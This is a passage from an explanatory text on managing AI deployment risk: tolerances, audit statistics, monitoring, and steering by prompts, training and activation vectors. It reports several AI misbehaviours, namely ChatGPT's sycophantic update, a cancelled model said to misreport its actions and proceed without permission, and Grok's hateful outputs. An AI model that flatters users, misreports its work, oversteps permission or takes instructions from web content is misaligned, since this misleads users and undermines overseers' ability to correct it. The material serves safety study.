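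## Deciding when a measurement calls for action

Once a team has estimated a failure rate and a range around it, someone has to decide whether that rate is tolerable. The decision is easier to defend if the organisation set its limit before seeing the estimate, because afterwards a launch date or revenue target usually gives people a reason to prefer one answer.

### From a tolerance to a trigger

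In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI define risk tolerance as a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. They prefer to state it as probability times severity over a period, for example as a limit on the yearly chance of damage costing a given sum. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a described scenario with a numerical probability. One of their examples is a chance of at most 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

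No one can measure such a probability directly, so Campos and colleagues translate it into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test, stands in for the risk, and a key control indicator stands in for how well the protections work. Each has a threshold, and if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must reach a stated level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. If the developer can't meet the control threshold, it has to stop development until it can.

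Once a company has chosen any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold, the third follows. Suppose the maker of the invented dosing assistant will tolerate at most 60 injuries a week. If one unsafe dose in 50 causes an injury, that allows 3,000 unsafe conversations out of 10 million, or 0.03 per cent. The risk indicator is the rate at which the model writes unsafe doses before any filter, and the control indicator is the share that the filter blocks:

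required share blocked = 1 − (tolerated rate / rate before the filter)

Suppose a company decides that unsafe doses may reach users in at most 0.03 per cent of conversations. If the model writes an unsafe dose in 0.1 per cent of conversations, the filter has to block 70 per cent of those doses. If a new version raises the rate to 0.3 per cent, the filter has to block 90 per cent. If the best available filter blocks only 80 per cent, the company can't release a model that writes unsafe doses in more than 0.15 per cent of conversations.

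Sixty injuries a week is an uncomfortable figure to put in a policy, but a company that wrote only "0.03 per cent" would be accepting the same injuries without noticing. The figure also depends on the least certain number in the calculation, the share of unsafe doses that cause an injury. If that share is one in 20, the same limit allows 150 injuries a week. Campos and colleagues concede that such links between indicators and harm are still hard to establish for AI.

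They argue that regulators should in principle set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues describe two limits in British nuclear regulation. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Safety engineers commonly require risks in between to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. The invented company copies this pattern with two triggers, levels at which it must take a stated action. At 0.01 per cent it must investigate and look for improvements, and at 0.03 per cent it must restrict dosing answers.

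In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no AI developer that stated its risk tolerance this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a provider that doesn't state its tolerance still has one, implied by the protections it chose, but that outsiders struggle to examine an implicit tolerance.

Many developers instead judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which might be their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can then rise gradually without anyone noticing. If the invented company allowed each version to fail 15 per cent more often than the last, the failure rate could double after five versions without any release breaking the rule, which a fixed limit would prevent.

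### Grids, expected harm and capability thresholds

The most familiar way to judge a risk is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The EU's Code of Practice accepts entries as simple as "unlikely" and "high". Grids are quick, and people can fill them in without reliable numbers. But each cell covers a wide range, so a grid can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a grid treats 10 to 100 injuries a week as one band of likelihood, and puts the line between moderate and severe at ten days in hospital. One fault causes 90 injuries a week that each need nine days in hospital, and another causes 12 that each need 11 days. The grid ranks the second fault higher, although it leads to 132 hospital days a week and the first leads to 810.

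An estimate of expected harm gets that comparison right. But it needs a figure for how often a failure injures someone, and for the invented assistant that figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate also treats one person's 100 days in hospital as equal to one day each for 100 people, which many would dispute. Harms such as lost privacy or discrimination may be impossible to quantify sensibly.

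Totals can also hide a problem. In CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju give each component of a system a risk budget but require only that the sum of the risks stay within the sum of the budgets, so one component can exceed its budget if another stays far enough below its own. Suppose the invented assistant's unsafe doses for adults fall from 1,400 to 700 a week while those for children rise from 600 to 1,200. The total falls from 2,000 to 1,900 even though unsafe doses for children have doubled. A separate trigger for children would catch this. Ziosi and colleagues regard it as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable, but it seems fair to say that it should when the victims are a distinct group.

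Several AI companies' safety policies use capability thresholds, which trigger protections when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. They make sense for a hazard such as help with a biological weapon, where waiting for a measured rate of harm would mean waiting for an attack. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability shows only that a harm is possible, and leaves out circumstances such as who is trying to cause it. A capability threshold would be useless for the invented assistant, since any model that can discuss medicines can state a wrong dose. The assistant's maker could reasonably use a grid to do a first sort of dozens of suspected faults, and expected harm to assess the few it has measured.

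### One audit, two readings

The pharmacists' audit, an invented example, gave a point estimate and separate upper bounds for the flagged and unflagged groups. The point estimate came entirely from flagged conversations.

| Figure compared with the triggers | Rate | Unsafe conversations a week | Action under the invented policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.018% | 1,800 | Investigate, and leave dosing answers on |
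| Sum of the upper bounds | 0.036% | about 3,600 | Restrict dosing answers |

The same audit therefore supports two different actions. The second reading is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that both groups are near their upper limits at once. It also includes about 1,500 cases that nobody has seen, only because the sample of unflagged conversations, which contained no cases, is not enough to rule them out.

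Even so, there is a good argument for using the upper bound, which is that companies then have to read more conversations to keep their products running. Suppose a company reads only 1,000 random conversations and finds nothing. Its point estimate is zero, so under a rule based on point estimates it carries on, although by the rule of three its true rate could be 0.3 per cent, ten times the restriction trigger. Such a rule rewards companies for reading less. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty in the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out, and comparing the upper bound with the trigger is a simple way to include it.

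The objection is that restriction also harms people. In the invented example, about a million conversations each week ask about a dose, and some 998,000 of them contain no unsafe answer. Some of the people turned away would find a pharmacist, but others would guess the dose. A new feature with little traffic could also never pass, because it would have too few conversations to bring the upper bound down.

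Better sampling would settle the matter in this case. If the pharmacists drew their 20,000 unflagged conversations only from those in which a user asks about a dose, the summed upper bound would probably fall to roughly 0.025 per cent, and both readings would justify an investigation. At two minutes a conversation, the work would take 17 pharmacists about a week. If the higher reading was correct, 72 people would be injured during that week, 12 more than the company's tolerance.

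The invented company might therefore use the point estimate to decide whether to investigate and the upper bound to decide whether to restrict the system, allowing one week for a better audit before a restriction takes effect. It could switch off answers about children's doses during that week. Other rules would be defensible, provided the company chooses one before it has both figures, because afterwards it could justify whichever action it prefers.

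### Who decides, and who has to prove what

Campos and colleagues want each risk to have an owner, a named senior manager who is responsible for it. A chief risk officer runs the risk management process and challenges the owner's decisions but doesn't make them, so that the person giving advice isn't also defending a product. A board committee oversees both, and internal auditors who report to that committee check that the process works. Campos and colleagues also recommend clear go/no-go rules and quick escalation when a risk changes.

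When the evidence is weak, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. In many safety-critical industries, the operator has to show that its system is safe enough, often through a structured argument backed by evidence, called a safety case. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2025, when it applied its stronger protections to one model without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

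Nobody can prove that a rare failure will never happen, so requiring proof would keep almost everything off the market. Ziosi and colleagues note that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. But the company holds the logs, pays the raters and chooses the sample size, while a patient has at most one bad conversation to show. This is a strong reason to put the burden of evidence on the company when the harm is serious or permanent. For a harmless annoyance, it is fair to ask critics to show that the problem is common.

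A company can also base the authority to act on how much harm a mistake would do. In the invented company, either the lead pharmacist or the chief risk officer can restrict dosing answers for a week without anyone's consent. Only the risk owner can lift the restriction, and the chief risk officer can refer that decision to the board. One manager under commercial pressure therefore cannot keep a dangerous feature running by declining to act, and a needless restriction lasts a few days.

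### Alarms on data that keep arriving

A one-off audit leads to one decision, but a deployed system produces new data every week. Suppose the invented pharmacists read 20,000 random conversations each week to see whether the failure rate has risen above 0.01 per cent. At exactly that rate they would expect two unsafe conversations, and would see five or more in about 5 per cent of weeks. An alarm at five cases therefore has a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, which sounds acceptable. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

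1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93

The team would have two or three false alarms in an average year and might well start to ignore them. It could raise the threshold to eight cases, which would reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 6 per cent. But if the true rate rose to 0.03 per cent, the alarm would then go off in only 26 per cent of weeks, compared with about 70 per cent at a threshold of five.

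Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence across weeks. The simplest version asks how many times more likely each week's count would be at a rate of 0.03 per cent than at 0.01 per cent. With six cases expected at the higher rate and two at the lower, the answer is:

weekly score = 3^(number of cases) × e^(−4)

The team multiplies the scores and raises the alarm when the product reaches 20. If the true rate is 0.01 per cent or less, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many weeks the test runs. A week with two cases scores 0.16 and reduces the product, while a week with seven scores 40, which is enough to raise the alarm if the test has just started. Four cases a week would never trigger an alarm under the five-case rule, but each such week scores 1.48, so if the first eight weeks all had four cases, the product would reach 23.

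Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a more general test for models in use. It calculates an upper bound on the model's original error rate and a lower bound on its average error rate since release. The alarm sounds when:

lower bound since release > upper bound on original rate + tolerated increase

The lower bound is wide enough to stay valid under constant checking, at the price that the test needs more evidence before it reacts.

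Podkopaev and Ramdas's test uses only human labels, which are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds machine labels through prediction-powered inference. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the machine labels are poor, though poor labels delay the alarm. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions from medical and general tests. Each time step had one question with a human label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers added questions that the model could not answer. The average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when using human labels alone.

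That is a modest gain, and 220 steps is still a long delay. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole run in their main settings, so a stricter monitor would take longer. The errors in their experiment were common, whereas the invented team's failure is rare, so the team would do better to keep its stratified audit.

An average since release is also slow to reveal a new fault after a long good record. Suppose the invented assistant ran for 50 weeks at 0.01 per cent and then jumped to 0.05 per cent. Even with perfect measurement, the average would take another 50 weeks to reach 0.03 per cent. Zhang and colleagues aim to detect lasting deterioration and leave sudden changes to other methods. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and announcing a change when any test raises an alarm, but this gives weaker guarantees against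 false alarms. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) combines machine labels with a test for sudden changes, and its method can also select the cases most worth a human label. At the least, the invented team should restart its monitor with every new version.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

All these methods depend on someone measuring the failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company's release process included no measure of this fault.

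According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses with reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

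Before release, the model did well on most offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Staff called the version "HH", and users were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

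OpenAI says that some expert testers who talked to the model felt its behaviour was slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests. Both accounts say the company released the model because users responded positively.

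| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Staff monitor early use and feedback, and conclude by Sunday that the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | A rollback to an earlier version begins and takes about 24 hours |

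At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The correction was quick but incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored late-March version, "GG," was itself sycophantic, and that OpenAI didn't want to return to an earlier version because that would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The offline evaluations didn't measure sycophancy, so a good score was no evidence that the model was free of it. The A/B tests were misleading on this point because people tend to like flattery. A sycophantic model would be expected to win them, so the win should not have counted against the testers' concern.

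This is easy to say in hindsight. Testers probably feel uneasy about many models that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. But OpenAI could have treated the unease as a reason to investigate without cancelling the update. It could have written a few hundred questions that invite flattery and compared the new model's answers with the old one's. The idea was not new, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. A week's delay would have done little harm compared with exposing hundreds of millions of people to the fault.

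### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.

The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 shows that OpenAI had begun to measure sycophancy. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. Those figures show an improvement, but a company can measure a fault and still release a model that has it.

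The best evidence of an actual block came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but had become worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Deception was on the 2025 list, so OpenAI appears to have acted on its promise. In the same month, OpenAI described a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that GPT-6 Astra had to go through before staff could use it internally.

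One cancelled release can't show that the rule is applied consistently. These accounts come from OpenAI or rely on it, and they don't give the level of deception that would block a launch, so outsiders can't check whether other models passed with similar faults. The harder test would be a model that users love but testers distrust, as in April 2025. Commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

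### Choosing a response by speed and reversibility

OpenAI started with the two quickest corrections available. It changed the system prompt within hours, although the GPT-5 system card notes that such changes affect a model's output less than further training. The rollback took a day. In August, more than three months later, it released a model trained specifically to be less sycophantic. For the invented assistant, the order might be as follows.

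| Response | Time needed (illustrative) | How easily the company can undo it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off dosing answers | Minutes | At once | Users lose safe answers too |
| Change the system prompt | Hours | At once | The model may not follow it reliably |
| Roll back to the previous version | A day | Within a day | Old faults return |
| Add or tighten a filter | Days to weeks | Quickly | It may block correct doses |
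| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Only by returning to the old model | It can change unrelated behaviour |

If people are getting hurt, the team should start at the top of this table, because a mistaken shutdown can be reversed the same afternoon, while an overdose may do permanent damage. The team can work on a slower, more precise remedy while the feature is off. For a mild fault, a prompt change may be enough until the next planned version. Rollback is an option only if the company has kept the earlier version working and knows its failure rate. Otherwise, the company may exchange one fault for another, as OpenAI did with GG.

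None of these measures helps a user who already has the wrong dose. The invented company would have to contact the people in the confirmed cases, and it couldn't take back a mistaken message. It should still send the message once a pharmacist has checked the conversation, because a needless phone call to a doctor does little harm.

The policy should also state what ends a restriction. The invented company requires two consecutive weekly audits with an upper bound below 0.02 per cent before it restores dosing answers. This threshold is lower than the 0.03 per cent at which it switched them off, so that it does not switch the service on and off every week when the rate hovers near the limit.

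## Changing how the model behaves

Switching off answers about dosing temporarily stops people from receiving wrong doses, but the fault is still in the model. To correct it, a team can rewrite the model's instructions, train it further, or alter its internal activations as it writes. These are all forms of steering, which means changing how the model itself behaves.

Not every organisation can use all three methods. A deployer can almost always edit its own system prompt. Further training requires access to the model's weights, or a developer that offers training as a service. Activation steering requires control over the model's computation, which a company that uses another firm's model over the internet rarely has.

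### How a system prompt works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), given all the text before it:

P(next token | system prompt, conversation so far)

The system prompt is at the start of that text, so editing it shifts the probabilities in every reply. Suppose the invented assistant's team adds the line "Before giving a dose for a child, ask for the weight and its unit." New conversations would include it within minutes, and deleting it would bring back the old behaviour just as fast. OpenAI edited the system prompt first when ChatGPT became too flattering because of this speed.

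An instruction can also be quite precise, because plain language can describe a condition such as a weight with no unit. "Be careful with doses" would be much worse, because the model would have to work out what care involves and would probably add a warning to every answer, including the correct ones.

An instruction makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The model's training and the user's messages also affect its replies, and the instruction's effect may fade. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which models drifted from a persona set by the system prompt within a few turns, as they paid less attention to the prompt. If the invented system prompt has 300 words and a parent's first question has 50, the prompt makes up 86 per cent of the text. After 6,000 words of conversation, it makes up 5 per cent. Share of text doesn't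 measure influence, but the team should test a new instruction late in long conversations as well as in first replies.

The ease of editing is also a risk, because a few words can change what every user sees without the delay of a training run.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt, and it began raising false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that two days later xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust that May, and The Decoder noted at the time that xAI had not said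 whether the same change was responsible.

Whoever edited Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not disclose who had made the change or how. Grok produced what it presented as the offending instruction, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly treats that as weak evidence, since a chatbot can invent an account of its own prompt.

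The next failure came within two months. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds Grok restored old instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company then removed the old code, restructured the surrounding system and published the new prompt.

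Publishing the prompts had not exposed the problem beforehand. One of the instructions xAI blamed was to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people, but Willison could not find that text in the history of the published prompts. He also criticised xAI for updating the public files by hand. A review of those files would have missed the instruction, because it reached the model by another route. A team should therefore log and review the complete text the model receives, after every program has added its part.

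The explanations from xAI and its owner also imply different remedies. The company blamed the code, but Musk blamed the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes his 12 July post, which said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be partly right. Old instructions could have triggered the behaviour, and training could have made the model more likely to produce it. In that case, a better prompt would reduce the problem without removing it.

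xAI made further corrections on 15 July, this time to the newer Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found posts about "MechaHitler", which came from the publicity around an earlier failure. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Web content was in effect acting as a second source of instructions. Willison (2025) identifies the most relevant change as a new line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis".

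By November 2025, xAI was regularly releasing the full prompts for several Grok products, while Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products. This seems to conflict with xAI's GitHub page, which still listed a public collection of Grok prompts in September 2026. But a public collection can fall behind the live system, as xAI's did in July 2025, and outsiders can't easily check whether the two match.

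### Training on examples, rewards and written rules

Further training changes the weights, so the new behaviour doesn't depend on an instruction in every conversation. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects good answers and adjusts the weights to make them more probable. OpenAI uses ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Supervised fine-tuning works well when somebody can write down the right answer. For the invented assistant, a hundred pharmacists could write 5,000 correct replies about children's weights, though the model might learn to copy their phrasing more easily than it learns to do the arithmetic.

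In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers that the model has written itself. The score can come from people's preferences, a model trained to predict those preferences, or an automatic check. Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so this method can cover more cases. However, the model learns to produce whatever scores highly. If the invented assistant's graders preferred confident replies and did not look up the doses, training would make the assistant state wrong doses more confidently.

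A developer can also train a model on a written specification. In OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, the developer gives a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before answering) a user's request together with the relevant policy and records its reasoning and answer. A second model discards examples that break the policy. The developer then trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. If the policy changes, the developer has to train the model again, whereas a deployer can edit a system prompt the same day.

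Training is slower and more expensive than prompting, and its effects can weaken in use. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first expresses suicidal intent, but give an unsafe answer after many more messages.

Training may also hide a problem rather than fix it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to conceal the knowledge but leave it in the weights. Similarly, a hypothetical assistant trained to stop stating a particular wrong dose could still state it when someone asks in an unusual way.

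### Safe completions

For years, developers mainly trained models to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show why this is brittle. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound remotely. It answered in full when the request was worded technically, but refused when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

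Safe-completion training judges the model's answer rather than the user's request. The model learns three kinds of response: a full answer when the request is harmless, a general answer without dangerous detail when the subject is restricted, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives when even partial help would be unsafe. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing to match, so that it depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm rather than on whether the user wants advice on doing wrong. The model should still refuse if somebody states a clear intention to hurt people, even if the information is general.

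During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the safety of each reply, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a parent tells the invented assistant that a child weighs "44", with no unit, and asks for a dose. The scores might be as follows.

| Invented reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum dose for 44 kg | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
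| Refuses to discuss doses | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Asks for the unit and explains how weight affects the dose | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a reply with a safety score of zero gets zero overall, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low even though it is perfectly safe. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a good alternative, so the model can still score well when it cannot do what the user asked.

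Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two ways, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, with the older o3. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. But those two models also differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of the method's effect.

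There, safe completions improved safety when the user's intent was unclear. Safety stayed about the same on other prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The human ratings are more convincing. Outside reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which reply.

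| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: chosen as more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: replies rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: chosen as more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Counting failures would miss this improvement. Even so, reviewers in both comparisons judged about one in ten replies from the models with safe-completion training to be unsafe, on prompts chosen for their difficulty.

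*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on training models to explain their refusals and offer safer alternatives.

The method applies only partly to wrong doses. OpenAI designed it for dangerous requests, where the model can answer correctly and the issue is how much to reveal. The invented assistant usually states an unsafe dose by mistake, and a grader that lacks the same information would score the reply as safe and helpful. To train against such errors, the team would have to give the grader the correct dose from the formulary. Safe completions fit better when the right response is to point out that information is missing, as with the weight of "44".

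### Why fixing one behaviour can shift others

All of a model's behaviour comes from the same weights, so training that changes its answers about doses can change its answers about anything else. Training on cautious medical replies might make the invented assistant vaguer about opening hours. Lu and colleagues note that training a model after it has first learned from text can push its character in unexpected directions.

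Rewards can interact as well. Suppose the invented team scores replies for accuracy and for user approval, and gives accuracy a weight of w:

total reward = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × approval

Suppose the reward gives accuracy a weight of w and approval a weight of 1 − w. A correct but blunt reply scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a pleasant reply with a wrong dose scores 0.6 and 1.0. If w is 0.8, the correct reply earns the higher reward, 0.88 to 0.68, and it does so whenever w is above 0.6. Two engineers then each add a reward for something users like, and each addition lowers w by 0.12. Either change alone would leave w at 0.68, and the correct reply would still earn more. Both together lower w to 0.56, so training starts to favour the reply with the wrong dose.

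Testing each change separately would have found nothing. OpenAI suspects that a similar combination of changes made its updated model sycophantic, and concluded that a model needs a full review even when a change looks small. The team in this example should also test the combined version on ordinary questions, because nobody will be checking the answers about opening hours for faults.

### Adding a direction to the activations

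Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone and changes the activations directly. To steer for a trait, researchers collect text that shows the trait and text that does not, record the activations at one layer of the model (one stage of its computation), and subtract the averages:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

During use, they add a multiple of v to each activation h:

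h′ = h + a·v

A positive value of a strengthens the trait and a negative value weakens it. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the trait is caution about doses. Two invented cautious replies have activations (3, 4) and (5, 6), with a mean of (4, 5). Two invented incautious replies have activations (0, 2) and (2, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). Then v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4).

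A new reply's caution on this scale is its projection, the distance it reaches along v. The length of v is 5, so the projection of h is (3h₁ + 4h₂)/5. A reply at (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1.0. With a = 0.5, steering moves it to (2.5, 2.5), where the projection is 3.5. This also raises the first coordinate from 1 to 2.5. If that coordinate also affected the length of replies, the assistant would become wordier. Steering usually has side effects like this because a direction that carries one trait often overlaps with others.

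Steering makes the same addition to replies that are already careful. For example, a reply at (3, 3) has a projection of 4.2, which steering raises to 6.7, above the average of 6.4 for the cautious examples. The invented assistant might then add warnings to safe answers.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Their method automatically generates the contrasting examples from a plain-language description of the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the resulting vector can suppress a trait while the model is in use, including one that fine-tuning introduced by accident. It can also be used to monitor a trait, in which case the team measures the projection without changing anything. A rise in the projection for sycophancy would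 be a reason to read the conversation.

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventive steering, in which the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training. Suppose a set of training answers is useful but also slightly sycophantic. Because the vector supplies the sycophancy, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developer then removes the vector and, if the method works, the model has learned the useful part without the sycophancy. Preventive steering requires no extra computation when the finished model runs, unlike suppression during use, which has to continue in every conversation.

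### Where steering vectors fall short

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simpler methods. They took 500 concepts and tried to make two small Google models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, work each concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

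score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores zero on any of the three criteria gets zero overall, so steering cannot score well by making the model repeat one word. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

| Method | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
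| ReFT-r1, a steering vector learned by training | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Prompting clearly worked best, and by a wider margin on the larger model. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split activations into many simpler features, did poorly, and Wu and colleagues partly blame bad labels for those features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, support that explanation. When they labelled features using posts that people had already tagged by topic, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, but still not as well as prompting.

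These scores understate what steering might offer for safety. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that instruction-following models are already good at adding a topic to an answer when asked. Steering may be more useful for suppressing bad behavior that the user's own words provoke, because a user's message can compete with an instruction but cannot switch off steering, which is applied to the model's internal calculations.

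The same benchmark also supports using these vectors for detection. Wu and colleagues measured how well each method recognised a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference of means scored 0.942, and a language model that read the text scored 0.929. For the invented assistant, a detector of this kind would take little compute and could pick out conversations to read, although most of its flags would still be false if the failure was rare.

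*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) finds that steering works on average, but that its effect varies between inputs and is unreliable for many behaviours. An average improvement could hide a group of patients for whom the vector does nothing. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly worked on making steering signals, leaving open how to judge their reliability in practice.

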